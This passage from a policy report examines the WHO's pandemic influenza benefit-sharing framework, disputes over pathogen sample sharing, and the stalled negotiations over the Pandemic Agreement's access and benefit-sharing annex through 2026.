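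Production may fall well short of that. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* (Marsden and Mazur, 2025) cites WHO estimates that the world could make 8.26 billion doses of pandemic vaccine a year in the best case and 4.13 billion in a moderate one. Eleven percent of the moderate figure is about 450 million doses. H5N1 would probably require two doses per person, so the WHO's share would protect some 470 million people in the best case and 225 million in the moderate one, or less than 6 percent and 3 percent of the world's population.

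The contracts therefore could not supply everyone who lacks vaccine, but they could provide early doses for health workers or help contain an outbreak. Marsden, who works for Sanofi, and Mazur think countries may need more than the framework can deliver. They suggest also signing purchase agreements with manufacturers on behalf of poorer countries before a pandemic starts.

The WHO has also secured up to 5 million courses of antiviral medicine, according to its *15 years of PIP implementation*. In all, it has signed more than 100 SMTA2 contracts, most of them with universities and research institutes. It reviews the contracts with manufacturers at least every four years so that companies' commitments stay up to date when their products or production change.

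### The Partnership Contribution

All these products become available only in a pandemic. The framework's other main benefit, the Partnership Contribution, is a yearly cash payment to the WHO from companies that use its influenza network and make influenza vaccines, diagnostic tests or drugs. A company can owe the payment without having signed an SMTA2. Roche, the maker of Tamiflu, was among the largest contributors in the early years even though it had no such contract.

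WHO set the yearly total at half of the network's running costs. The total was around $28 million at first, and since 2025 the companies have owed $33.7 million a year. The running costs are used only to set the amount. The money goes to disease surveillance, regulation, planning and other preparations, rather than simply covering the laboratories' costs, and part of it is held in reserve for a pandemic.

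Each company's share depends on its sales of seasonal influenza products. In one early year, Roche, GlaxoSmithKline and Sanofi Pasteur each owed about $6.2 million, while more than a dozen small contributors owed less than $3,000 each. Because the share does not depend on which viruses a company used, the WHO can bill companies without tracing their products to particular samples.

Companies have paid reliably. In *Governing Pandemics Snapshot*, Suerie Moon reports that the WHO has collected $355 million since 2012, 97 percent of what it expected. Yet Marsden and Mazur describe the payments as voluntary. Governments adopted the framework, and their resolution does not bind companies that never signed it. Companies probably pay partly because they need the network's strains for seasonal vaccines every year. The sums are also small for the industry. Moon cites an estimate of $9 billion for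 the seasonal vaccine market in 2025, and $33.7 million is less than 0.4 percent of that.

The money has supported work in 86 countries. Rawlings and colleagues report that it helped 37 countries update their pandemic plans and 16 reach the WHO's standard for a stable, well-functioning medicines regulator. Forty-eight countries received help with regulation before or during the COVID-19 pandemic, and 47 of them licensed at least one COVID-19 vaccine. Eight of these countries had received no vaccine in the 2009 pandemic but licensed one for COVID-19 within 15 days of the WHO's emergency approval. These results are encouraging, but without a comparison group it is hard to know how many of the countries would have managed this anyway. A licence also does not guarantee supply.

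Manufacturers are less satisfied with how the WHO spends the money. Marsden and Mazur write that companies can comment on spending plans but feel the WHO gives their comments too little weight. The companies also object to spending on broader topics, such as misinformation during epidemics, and want the money spent only on influenza. The two sides disagree partly about what preparedness means. A country that can license vaccines quickly and answer false rumours is better prepared for influenza, but also for other diseases, from which influenza companies may earn nothing.

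### Why seasonal flu makes the payments possible

Experience with crops shows how badly such a fund can do without a steady income. The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, or Plant Treaty, gives plant breeders access to a shared pool of crop material, and its Benefit-sharing Fund was supposed to return some of the gains. Morich and colleagues report that the fund raised $36.9 million from its launch in 2009 to the middle of 2025, mostly in voluntary donations from European governments. Only $0.8 million came from users of the material, or about $50,000 a year, compared with the roughly $28 million a year that influenza companies were paying.

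Users of the Plant Treaty's crop material contribute a portion of the profits from varieties they develop with it. Breeding a new variety may take years, and many attempts never produce one that sells, so the fund receives money only after a product succeeds. The influenza framework instead bases companies' payments on their current annual sales, whether or not they ever sell a pandemic vaccine.

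If the PIP Framework had followed the Plant Treaty and charged companies a share of their profits from pandemic vaccines, the WHO would have had little to spend on laboratories and planning before a pandemic, when that work is most useful. No influenza pandemic has occurred since the framework began, so the WHO would have collected money only from occasional sales, such as those to governments building stockpiles. Large profits would come only once a pandemic was under way.

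Seasonal influenza solves this problem because it gives the companies that would make pandemic vaccine something to sell every year. The framework does not cover the sharing of seasonal viruses, but each company's share of the payments depends on its sales of seasonal products.

Few other dangerous pathogens have a market comparable to influenza's. Moon notes that many cause only sporadic outbreaks, and that some future threats are still unknown. Many of the companies that work on these pathogens are small, rely on public funding and have little or no income from sales, so a payment based on sales would raise little from them before a pandemic. The influenza fund's success is weak evidence that a similar charge would work for those pathogens.

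The influenza market has weaknesses too. Marsden and Mazur report that high-income and upper-middle-income countries used 97 percent of seasonal vaccine doses in 2022, and that vaccination rates have recently fallen in high-income countries. Companies' total contribution follows the network's costs, so they would not automatically owe less if their sales fell. A smaller seasonal market would also leave less factory capacity to switch to a pandemic vaccine, so 11 percent of that output would be fewer doses.

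### Gaps in the contracts

The payments have been running for more than a decade, but nobody has yet had to deliver pandemic vaccine under an SMTA2. How well the promises would hold depends partly on the wording of the contracts, and WHO's model leaves the clauses on liability, termination, governing law and force majeure "to be agreed by the parties".

A force majeure clause excuses a party that cannot do what it promised because of an extraordinary event beyond its control, such as a war or an earthquake. Rourke found that contracts with manufacturers made significant use of broad, confidential force majeure clauses. Some defined force majeure to include pandemic influenza, so the pandemic that triggered a company's obligation to supply vaccine could also excuse the company from supplying it.

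Even with such a clause, a company whose factory was running normally might still have to deliver during a pandemic, because early contracts excused a delay or failure only where force majeure had caused it. A company whose workers were ill or whose suppliers had closed would have a better case for being excused. These contracts also counted embargoes, requisitions and other acts of government as force majeure, so a company would probably owe the WHO nothing for failing to deliver if a government seized the vaccine or banned its export.

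Outsiders cannot fully judge the risk because some of the terms are secret. The WHO publishes the signed contracts on its website, but the accompanying "term sheets" are confidential. Companies may have commercial reasons for this, such as keeping their production plans from competitors. Still, a health minister in a country that shares viruses cannot tell exactly when a company would be allowed to withhold the vaccine. The country is not a party to the contract, so it has to rely on the WHO to have negotiated well.

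The rules for settling disputes also vary. Under the model contract, a dispute that the parties cannot resolve by negotiation or similar means goes to binding arbitration. The contract with Denka Seiken, a Japanese manufacturer, provides for arbitration in Geneva under International Chamber of Commerce rules. Other contracts begin with conciliation, in which a third party helps the two sides seek a settlement but cannot impose one. According to Morich and colleagues, some contracts give little detail about which law or procedure applies.

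Even a clear right to arbitration might not produce vaccine in time, because early doses are the most valuable and a ruling could come after the worst of the pandemic. Strobeyko also thinks it unrealistic to expect the WHO to take well-funded companies to arbitration routinely. He would rely mainly on conciliation and on measures such as suspending a company's access to material. But in a pandemic, a company may already have the virus it needs. Threatening to withhold future viruses would probably matter most to a manufacturer that expects to keep making influenza vaccine.

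### Getting the virus without a contract

The companies receive the virus before the WHO receives any vaccine, and sometimes before signing a contract. Requiring a signature before every shipment had slowed virus sharing, so the WHO and its partners introduced an interim Shipment Notice, which lets a laboratory send the material while the WHO and the recipient are still negotiating. Under the notice, recipients must sign an SMTA2 in exchange for using the virus, or cancel their request if they do not accept this condition.

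This protects public health work from delays over contract terms, but it weakens the WHO's position. Once the virus has been shipped, the recipient no longer needs an agreement to get it, and the WHO has only a notice and an unfinished negotiation. The WHO can still point out that the recipient accepted the material on those terms, but the percentage of vaccine the WHO will receive is still undecided. This is a good reason to sign contracts with large manufacturers before an emergency, as the WHO has mostly done.

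Companies may also avoid an SMTA2 by building vaccines from digital sequences instead of physical samples. The framework's definition of covered material includes samples, modified viruses and certain genetic material, but Geng and Yu note that it leaves out sequence data. A company that uses only sequences may still owe the Partnership Contribution if it uses the network, so this gap affects the cash payments less than the vaccine promises.

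In 2011 governments recognised that public access to sequences was important for health, but that some countries considered publishing them sensitive. They left the question to the framework's advisory group. In 2019 the Assembly closed a different gap by clarifying how SMTA2 applies to certain indirect uses of physical material, according to the second edition of WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework for the sharing of influenza viruses*.

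### Getting the vaccine across borders

Even if every company that signed a supply contract wanted to keep its promise in a pandemic, governments could still stop the vaccine from leaving their countries. Rawlings and colleagues acknowledge that the contracts are subject to national customs and export rules. They expect the contracts to prevent a repeat of the long wait that poorer countries faced for COVID-19 vaccines, but warn that export bans would seriously undermine the contracts.

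Marsden and Mazur think the risk is real. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 104 countries banned or limited exports of vaccines or the materials to make them. Some companies have promised the WHO up to 15 percent of their output, but Marsden and Mazur doubt that these companies could export that much from countries such as India, the United States, South Korea and China while people there were still waiting for vaccine. A government might tolerate losing a few percent of its doses more easily than a larger share, but political pressure to keep all of them could be intense.

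The WHO has asked governments for assurances that they would let companies fulfil their contracts. Governments may not keep these assurances once there is a shortage, as the American donation promise in 2009 suggests. Marsden and Mazur recommend explicit commitments from the governments of producing countries, agreed before a pandemic. They also propose that the WHO, manufacturers and governments rehearse deliveries to find out where delays would occur.

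Some obstacles would be in the receiving countries. A health ministry has to license the vaccine, transport it and find staff to give it to people willing to take it. Many low-income countries routinely vaccinate children but have little experience of vaccinating adults against influenza. The yearly payments from companies are already helping with some of this preparation, before any pandemic begins.

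## Whether conditions on access slow the sharing of outbreak information

A laboratory that wants a sample of a pathogen outside the PIP Framework, such as a seasonal influenza virus, may have to find out what the provider's law requires, apply for permission and negotiate a contract. The main objection to access and benefit-sharing is that these steps delay warnings and vaccines when they are most urgent.

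The evidence on whether access conditions slow sharing comes from a few disputes that became known because somebody complained. It leaves out shipments that arrived on time under a benefit-sharing law, and outbreaks that a government kept quiet about because it expected to lose by reporting them. The disputes also don't show how fast the samples would have moved without conditions. A good test would compare similar outbreaks in countries with and without such conditions.

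### Seasonal influenza and national access laws

The WHO studied the effects of the Nagoya Protocol in 2016. According to PAHO (2023), the WHO's regional office for the Americas, the study concluded that the protocol affects the response to infectious diseases and offers opportunities to advance both public health and fairness. A later WHO report repeated the point about opportunities. The sequence database GISAID objected in its *Report on the Public Health Implications of Nagoya Protocol, 13 May 2019* (2019) that the WHO had overlooked delays that had already happened.

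In late 2018, according to GISAID, several national influenza centres in Southeast Asia and South America held back seasonal viruses because sending them would have conflicted with new national laws. These centres had long records of sharing on time. Their viruses missed one of the meetings at which experts recommend vaccine strains. Because these meetings happen only twice a year, a shipment that is a few weeks late can arrive too late to be considered for a whole season's vaccine. The delay worsens the vaccine only if the missing virus would have changed the choice of strains, which is hard to establish afterwards.

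IFPMA, which represents pharmaceutical companies, told the World Health Assembly that some countries had stopped sharing seasonal viruses altogether. IFPMA and GISAID both have a stake in the matter, since IFPMA's members would have to pay for benefits and GISAID depends on laboratories being free to share. But IFPMA attributed its information to the WHO Collaborating Centres, which receive the viruses. *International Sharing of Human Pathogens to Promote Global Health Security*, a legal overview from the American Society of International Law, notes that the WHO also expressed concern about late vaccine strains.

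Supporters of the protocol reply that its critics overstate this evidence. People's Health Movement's *14.4 The public health implications of implementation of the Nagoya Protocol* (2021) argues that the reported delays concerned only seasonal influenza, and that nobody had identified any for pandemic influenza because the PIP Framework covers it. If so, the delays come more from the lack of agreed terms than from benefit-sharing itself, since a country that has already accepted the terms doesn't need to negotiate when a laboratory asks for a virus.

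The distinction between seasonal viruses and those with pandemic potential is useful, but the record does not fit it neatly. In 2022 the WHO secretariat told the Executive Board that national access rules may have affected the sharing of both. There had also been a long dispute over a bird flu virus from China.

### Disputes over MERS, Zika and H7N9 samples

In June 2012 a 60-year-old man in Saudi Arabia died of an unidentified infection. Ali Mohamed Zaki, a microbiologist in Jeddah, mailed a sample to the virologist Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands. That September, Fouchier identified a new coronavirus, later named MERS. By late 2018 it had infected more than 2,200 people and killed nearly 800, according to GloPID-R's *MERS-CoV Data Sharing Case Study Report* (2018).

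Erasmus patented its method of synthesizing the MERS virus. Medical Xpress (2013) reported that other laboratories had to sign an agreement that could trigger a payment before they received samples. In May 2013 Keiji Fukuda, a senior WHO official, said the agency was "struggling with diagnostics" because of a dispute over who owned the samples, according to CIDRAP's *Limits on use of samples said to delay MERS-CoV efforts*. Officials said the agreement had delayed antibody tests, which can show past infection. Erasmus denied obstructing anyone. It said it had sent the virus to many laboratories free of charge, according to CIDRAP's *Saudis to send animal samples to US in MERS-CoV probe*.

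Saudi Arabia complained that it did not learn of the discovery for three months and that the patent had delayed its own test kits. But about three months passed between the patient's death and the identification of the virus. Ordinary laboratory work, done before the transfer terms had any effect, may therefore explain some of the delay in notification.

MERS is an awkward case for critics of benefit-sharing, because a laboratory in a rich country set the conditions, not the country where the patient died. Zaki had sent the sample informally, as influenza scientists had done for decades, and had attached no conditions, but the laboratory later added its own. Margaret Chan, then the WHO's director-general, asked governments why their scientists would send specimens abroad in this way and let others claim intellectual property rights.

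In early 2016, doctors suspected that Zika, a mosquito-borne virus, was causing birth defects. Samples from Brazil were scarce because the country had passed a new law on genetic resources but had not yet written the rules for applying it. Paulo Gadelha, president of the state-run Oswaldo Cruz Foundation, told reporters that scientists could not send samples abroad even if they wanted to, "because it's considered a crime" (Medical Xpress, 2016).

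US and UN officials estimated that Brazil had shared fewer than 20 samples, when experts wanted hundreds or thousands. Many national laboratories relied on older strains from the Pacific and Africa. FOX 26 Houston's *After criticism, Brazil transferring Zika samples to US* reports that Brazil sent more samples once the shortage became public. Scientists had lacked a legal way to get permission, and Gadelha did not describe any haggling over price. A government could fix that legal gap without giving up its claim to benefits. Still, a country that adopts an access law risks having it half finished when an outbreak starts.

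Lawrence Gostin, a health law scholar at Georgetown University, expected countries to be reluctant to share freely without some assurance that others would not shut them out later, according to the Daily Herald's *Brazil considers reforming biosecurity law amid criticism*. If he was right, Brazil's government might still have been unwilling to share even after the legal obstacle was removed.

The longest documented delay involved H7N9 bird flu. *China Has Withheld Samples of a Dangerous Flu Virus* (Baumgaertner, 2018) reported in August 2018 that China had withheld samples from the United States for over a year. A US health official said such transfers normally take several months (University of Toledo, *China has not provided samples of the dangerous virus, H7N9*, 2018), so only part of the wait was unusual. The United States had already stockpiled an H7N9 vaccine but wanted the newer virus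 because the old vaccine might no longer work.

China's reasons for withholding the samples are unclear. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Persistence, persuasion pays off with critical global health security story* points to a trade dispute, in which the United States proposed tariffs on Chinese pharmaceutical products in April 2018. China had already been withholding the samples for months by then, so the tariffs may have prolonged the delay but cannot have started it.

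H7N9 falls under the PIP Framework, which governments had adopted six years before the delay began. The delay therefore weakens the claim that agreed terms had prevented delays for potentially pandemic viruses. It also weakens the opposite claim, that bargaining over benefits holds up samples, because the framework had already settled the benefits. China could still withhold samples because the framework does not oblige countries to send them.

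### When reporting an outbreak brings losses

The usual reply to the objection about delay is that governments will also share less if sharing harms them. The best-known example is South Africa, which told the WHO on November 24, 2021, about a new variant of the COVID-19 virus that scientists there and in Botswana had found. The next day Britain announced a ban on flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours. The WHO named the variant Omicron on November 26, and the European Union and the United States moved to restrict travel from southern Africa the same day. The American restrictions covered eight countries and lasted until December 31.

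South Africa's foreign ministry protested that the travel bans punished the country for being good at sequencing. Tulio de Oliveira, who led one of the sequencing teams, warned that cancelled flights could leave laboratories without the chemicals they needed to track Omicron. The bans also came too late to keep the variant out. Dutch authorities later found Omicron in samples taken on November 19 and 23, before South Africa had told the WHO.

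South Africa clearly suffered for reporting quickly, but its scientists still reported two more Omicron lineages, BA.4 and BA.5, in April 2022. Any deterrent effect may have been stronger on other governments that had less confidence in their scientists or more to lose from a travel ban. A health ministry can wait another week for confirmation or spend less on looking for variants, and outsiders would have trouble telling either from a lack of capacity.

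South Africa was losing flights and tourists, so a share of vaccines would not have directly addressed its complaint. Doses that arrive months later may not make up for an immediate loss of trade. Limits on travel bans, or compensation for them, would have addressed the complaint more directly. The Omicron case is therefore better evidence that governments have reasons to withhold outbreak information than that benefit-sharing would overcome those reasons.

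Congolese scientists also kept releasing virus sequences despite travel restrictions in 2026. The Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda declared an Ebola outbreak on May 15, and the CDC records that the United States announced temporary entry restrictions on May 18. The releases continued through the summer.

### How sequence data changes the problem

Sharing sequence data instead of physical samples avoids several causes of delay. A physical sample needs packaging, permits and a licensed carrier, and the government that holds it can refuse each request separately. A laboratory can post a sequence online within minutes of finishing it, and thousands of people can use it at once. But the provider then loses most of its leverage. It cannot take the sequence back from a company that refuses to share a vaccine, so any conditions have to be part of the rules for using the database.

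GenBank, the main US database, has almost no such rules. It exchanges data with partners in Europe and Japan, and anyone can use the sequences anonymously and pass them on, according to the UCSC Genomics Institute's *Scientists call for fully open sharing of coronavirus genome data*. The article describes an appeal by Rolf Apweiler of the European Bioinformatics Institute and others for researchers to put their coronavirus sequences in these open databases. Open access makes it easy to combine sequences with other data and build new tools from them, but a provider may never learn who used its data.

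Access laws have begun to affect even the open databases. In June 2026 DDBJ, GenBank's Japanese partner, announced that it would ask submitters to confirm that their data can be openly shared. Its *Revision of the BSI Terms of Use (Access and Benefit-Sharing)* (2026) attributes the change to a request from the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity. The confirmation creates no duty to pay, but a scientist who is unsure what the national law allows may now hesitate before submitting.

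GISAID gives data providers more protection than GenBank does. Users must register, accept its terms and log in with personal credentials. GISAID criticises GenBank for leaving submitters' rights unprotected, and presents its own popularity as proof that its rules encourage sharing. GISAID (2026) reports that by January 2026 the average country had placed 90 percent of its COVID-19 virus sequences only in GISAID.

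This average counts every country equally, so Niue, with 39 sequences, weighs as much as a country with millions. Laboratories may also have chosen GISAID because they already used it for influenza. The figure shows that registration and terms of use did not put most countries off, but not how much they would have shared if GenBank had been the only choice.

To protect data providers, someone has to police the users. GISAID has cut off some researchers' data feeds, which supply sequences in bulk, and critics have accused it of doing so without justification. GISAID's *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026) responds that one evolutionary biologist's feed had reached people who had not accepted the terms, and that the researcher kept ordinary access. Whoever is right, scientists who build outbreak-tracking tools on a restricted database can lose their data feeds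 in a dispute with its managers.

Pathoplexus, a database launched in 2024, lets submitters choose between open and restricted release. Open sequences go straight to GenBank and its partners. Restricted sequences appear on Pathoplexus immediately for use in public health and surveillance, but others generally cannot publish work based on them for up to a year, according to Nextstrain (2025), a project that tracks how viruses evolve and shares some staff with Pathoplexus. PHA4GE, a coalition for public health genomics, explains that some scientists fear losing credit if they release data at once. The restriction gives them time to submit their own paper.

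The restricted option shows that a condition need not delay the warning. Health agencies get the sequence immediately, and the limit applies only to what they and others do with it later. Under the influenza framework's Shipment Notice, the virus similarly goes out before the contract is signed. But the terms at GISAID and Pathoplexus mostly protect scientific credit and control over data. Neither database requires a company to promise vaccine before seeing a sequence. A company might accept a rule about who publishes first and still refuse to give up a tenth of its doses, so the success of these databases is weak evidence of how a stricter one would fare.

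Sequences also cannot replace every sample. The Microbiologist (2026) reports that when the 2026 Ebola outbreak began, laboratories had no live virus from it to check new diagnostic tests against. On May 20 the Charité hospital in Berlin admitted an American who had caught the virus in the DRC. Researchers there extracted the virus's genetic material from a throat swab and made a reference standard, which nine laboratories used to assess four tests within two weeks. As with Zika in Puerto Rico, foreign scientists got what they needed when an infected person turned up elsewhere. Governments cannot count on this, and by the time it happens, the disease has already crossed a border.

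### The 2026 Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks

Bundibugyo virus caused the Ebola outbreak. It is a rarer relative of the virus the licensed Ebola vaccine targets. Laboratories in the DRC and Uganda shared their first results quickly. *Initial genomes from May 2026 Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (arambaut, 2026) appeared on virological.org, a discussion site for virus researchers, on May 18, three days after the two governments declared the outbreak. It compared the first complete genomes and found that the virus had newly jumped from an animal to people.

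More sequences followed on Pathoplexus. The genomicepi newsletter's *Ebola Bundibugyo Outbreak Dashboard* counted 16 by May 29, including 14 submitted by the DRC's national laboratory. Sequences were released 1 to 26 days after the samples were taken, with a median of 13. Some of those days probably passed before anyone knew which virus to look for, so they do not measure reluctance to share. *Ebola caused by Bundibugyo virus, 2026* (Pačes and Liegertová, 2026) reports that the database held 677 entries from the outbreak by August 26, 655 of them from the DRC. The count includes revised versions of the same sequence, so the number of patients is smaller. Nextstrain's *BDBV outbreak resources* (2026) describes a family tree of the virus that its team maintains with the Congolese laboratory.

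The longest delay came before anyone had a sequence to share. The Congolese laboratory's later analysis suggests that the sampled viruses had a common ancestor around mid-March, with a plausible range from February to April. The virus had therefore probably been spreading for about two months when the governments declared the outbreak. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to initial genomes of the Bundibugyo virus*, Daniela Manno of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine notes that the first rapid tests were negative because they targeted the more common Ebola virus. Changing the rules on sharing would not have shortened this delay, but better-equipped local laboratories might have, and benefit-sharing money can pay for them.

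The hantavirus outbreak began on the cruise ship MV Hondius. On May 2, the WHO learned of several severe respiratory illnesses among the passengers, according to NEJM Clinician (2026). Three days later, a test on a patient in Switzerland confirmed Andes virus, the only hantavirus known to spread between people. By May 8, scientists had posted a complete genome of the virus from this patient on virological.org. PHA4GE's *International collaboration aids unpacking of hantavirus genomics* (2026) reports that laboratories in South Africa, Senegal and the Netherlands also sequenced the virus within days.

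Patients from the ship ended up in several countries, so no government controlled all the samples the way Indonesia had controlled its H5N1 viruses. Several of the laboratories were also in countries that could expect to get any treatment early. The speed shows what willing and well-equipped laboratories can do, but it is weak evidence of how a government would behave if it had a monopoly on the samples and a grievance about vaccines.

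Ebola comes closer to that situation, because nearly all the samples came from the DRC. Think Global Health's *Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo* (2026) reports that the country shared the samples and sequences that vaccine developers needed. By mid-September the DRC had more than 7,800 confirmed cases and nearly 3,800 deaths. Moderna, one of the developers, had promised low- and middle-income countries at least 500,000 doses at reduced prices if regulators licensed its vaccine. Nobody had said how many would go to the DRC, when they would arrive or what they would cost. The sequences were public by then, so the DRC could no longer withhold them to get a firmer promise.

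## Why the 2025 Pandemic Agreement is waiting for its annex

Many developing countries shared COVID-19 samples without a firm promise of vaccines, then waited behind richer countries for doses. The Democratic Republic of the Congo later shared Ebola samples without such a promise too. In the treaty negotiations that followed the COVID-19 outbreak, developing countries refused to accept new duties without guaranteed benefits.

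### Unequal access to COVID-19 vaccines

The PIP Framework gave the WHO no claim on COVID-19 vaccines, because it covers only influenza. High-income countries bought most of the early supply through advance contracts and often ordered far more doses than their populations needed. Many poorer countries depended on COVAX, an international programme that bought and distributed vaccines, but shortages and export restrictions delayed its deliveries.

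*Pandemic Talks*, an opinion article in Health Policy Watch, says late and unequal access may have led to more than one million deaths. Medicines Law & Policy's *Will Europe block the Pandemic Agreement because of one word?* attributes a similar estimate, for vaccine hoarding alone, to *Nature*. Such estimates depend on assumptions about what would have happened had countries shared doses differently, so they give only a rough idea of the scale.

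The same number of doses would have saved more lives in some countries than in others, because COVID-19 was most dangerous to older people and the median age in much of Africa is about 19. But this does not resolve the complaint that health workers and older people in poor countries were still waiting for a first dose while richer countries vaccinated healthy young adults.

In the preamble to the Pandemic Agreement (WHO, 2025), governments later said they were "deeply concerned" by the inequities that hindered access to COVID-19 products. Developing countries had seen that general promises of solidarity did little for them in a shortage, and they wanted legal commitments before the next one.

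### How governments agreed on the main text

In December 2021, the World Health Assembly set up a body to negotiate the treaty. According to GHTC (2025), a coalition that promotes research on global health, the United States and the European Union wanted ambitious duties to watch for new diseases. The Africa Group, which negotiates for African countries, resisted because it doubted that these duties were fair and that its members could afford them. The other main dispute was over access and benefit-sharing.

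Negotiators missed their first deadline in May 2024, and the Assembly gave them more time. One of the last disputes, in April 2025, was over the word "voluntary". Germany insisted that companies should transfer vaccine technology only voluntarily and on mutually agreed terms, while developing countries wanted a stronger commitment. The final text drops the word and calls for transfer "as mutually agreed". A footnote defines this as "willingly undertaken and on mutually agreed terms", which gave Germany most of what it wanted.

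Dawn reported that all countries had approved every line of the 32-page text by the end of negotiations. The negotiators achieved this partly by moving the hardest questions about pathogens and vaccines into an annex they had not yet written.

### What Article 12 promises

Article 12 establishes the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system and sets out what the annex must contain. It calls for countries to share pathogens and sequence data rapidly and, "on an equal footing", for rapid and fair sharing of the benefits. All parts of the system must start operating at the same time, so governments cannot begin with access and leave benefits for later.

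The most specific promise is that in a "pandemic emergency", each participating manufacturer must give the WHO "rapid access targeting 20% of their real time production" of vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests for the pathogen, under a legally binding contract. The treaty uses this term only for a disease that is spreading widely between countries, overwhelming health systems and causing serious social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. The disease must also require a rapid, coordinated international response.

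The 20 percent has two parts:

- The company must donate "a minimum threshold of 10% of their real time production".
- It reserves the rest for the WHO at affordable prices, "with flexibility based on the nature and capacity of each participating manufacturer".

A company that makes 500 million doses would therefore donate at least 50 million and normally reserve up to another 50 million. Under the influenza contract that many vaccine makers signed, it would donate 40 million and reserve 10 million. The WHO would distribute the products according to health risk and need, with particular attention to developing countries.

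The WHO could receive less vaccine than these percentages imply. The 20 percent is a target, and a company with little spare capacity could ask to reserve less. The treaty also leaves the definition of "participating manufacturer" to the annex. If companies making only half of the world's vaccine took part, the WHO would receive at most about 10 percent of world production.

Article 12 requires much less when the WHO declares an international health emergency that is not a pandemic emergency. The annex must then include "options regarding access" to products, but the treaty sets no percentage. An Ebola outbreak concentrated in one country might never count as a pandemic emergency, so what that country received would depend on terms that governments have not yet agreed.

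The annex must also provide for yearly payments and offer options for training, research cooperation, and licences for manufacturers in developing countries. In return, laboratories and companies could expect clearer rules. Each government would review its access laws so that conflicting national requirements no longer applied to pathogens in the system. That could prevent some of the delays that laboratories blamed on such laws in 2018.

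### No signatures before the annex

The Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025. Countries can normally sign an agreement once it is adopted, but under Article 31 they cannot sign this one until the Assembly also adopts the annex. Morich and colleagues call this condition "an uncommon feature in international law".

After the annex is adopted, governments would still have to sign and ratify the treaty, which would take effect 30 days after the sixtieth ratification. The parties would hold their first conference within a year of that date.

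Governments could have put the unfinished PABS system in a protocol, a separate agreement that binds only the countries that join it. Some countries might then have accepted the treaty's surveillance duties without ever joining the protocol on vaccines. But an annex is "an integral part" of the Pandemic Agreement, so a country that joins the treaty normally accepts both.

The High Seas Treaty, which covers marine life outside national waters, entered into force in January 2026 without a final decision on how to share income from marine genetic resources. Developed countries that join must make yearly payments to a fund, and the parties will work out the sharing of income later. If the Pandemic Agreement had followed this model, countries could have begun applying its other articles while they negotiated over vaccines.

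### How the rule affects bargaining

The rule gives developing countries a veto over the rest of the treaty. If the EU wants binding duties on prevention and surveillance, it first has to agree on an annex that these countries will accept. Without the rule, the EU could have secured those duties first and then had less reason to compromise on benefits.

Countries with large vaccine industries also have a veto. If they reject the annex, the promise of 20 percent never takes effect. The side that loses less by waiting therefore has the advantage. A rich country can expect to buy vaccine in the next pandemic with or without a treaty, and many laboratories will keep publishing sequences. The rule helps developing countries avoid a bad agreement more than it helps them obtain a good one.

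The veto also depends on the WHO's habit of seeking consensus. *Talks Deadlock* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that by March 2026 progress was so slow that some civil society observers suggested putting the annex to a vote. The WHO's constitution lets the Assembly adopt a treaty by a two-thirds majority, which would be about 130 countries if every member voted. Roughly 100 low- and middle-income countries are calling for mandatory benefit-sharing, so they would need more support. Even if they won, the countries with the factories could decline to ratify the annex.

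Parts of the treaty that caused less trouble are also on hold. One article creates a WHO-coordinated network to buy, store and deliver health products in emergencies. Under others, governments should publish the terms of their vaccine purchases and avoid keeping unnecessarily large stockpiles. The Assembly told negotiators to begin planning the supply network only after they finish the annex. Poorer countries' veto is therefore delaying a network from which they would probably gain the most.

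Some of the provisions now on hold were hard to agree. Developed countries had asked for a second annex, on prevention and surveillance, which most developing countries strongly opposed. Third World Resurgence reports that the two sides settled on non-binding guidance. The treaty also doesn't guarantee poorer countries extra money for prevention and surveillance.

The EU says in a statement published by its diplomatic service, EEAS, that without the annex the world's ability to prevent and respond to pandemics will be limited. That is probably true, but the treaty's other articles often require only what a government considers appropriate or can afford. Governments can also act on those articles now, and the resolution that adopted the treaty urges countries to follow it voluntarily if a pandemic begins before the treaty enters into force. The delay matters most for things that governments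 cannot easily arrange alone, such as the supply network and the contracts with manufacturers.

### The negotiations since May 2025

The day after governments adopted the treaty, *Next Steps* (Cullinan, 2025) reported that they already disagreed about how to negotiate the annex. A working group open to all WHO members began in July 2025. In August it received 17 written proposals reflecting the views of about 100 countries.

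The six officials who steer the group released a seven-page first draft in October. Many delegations disliked it and used the November and December meetings to restore wording they thought it had left out. Morich and colleagues report that the draft grew to 37 pages. Governments had agreed on little beyond a few words on governance, including that the treaty's conference of parties would oversee the system with help from an advisory group.

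In January 2026, negotiators made some progress on defining a "pathogen with pandemic potential", the term that determines what the system covers. With 12 negotiating days left before the May deadline, they had still not seriously discussed how to fund the system.

The last session before the deadline ended on May 1 without an annex. WHO (2026) announced that countries needed more time, and on May 22 the Assembly extended the talks by a year, to May 2027. A special session could have adopted the annex as early as the end of 2026, but negotiators thought this unlikely, according to *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), a briefing for Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation.

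The extension also changed the group's task by requiring it to develop "legally binding contracts to be negotiated and signed with WHO". Buder notes that this makes it harder to rely on voluntary promises or leave the benefits for later. In July the group began comparing two designs for the system, one from the Africa Group and one from the EU.

Progress was still slow in September. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that the mood was calm and positions were moving closer, but countries reached no consensus. Some delegations saw no reason to rush, given what was at stake.

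The next round ran from November 2 to 13. Anne-Claire Amprou, a French diplomat who had co-chaired the final stage of the main treaty talks, joined the leadership. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the WHO's director-general, told negotiators that they did not need to design "a perfect system for all time". Afterwards the Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, said negotiators had made considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). They had not finished the annex, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) still gave May 2027 as the goal.

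### What the two sides want

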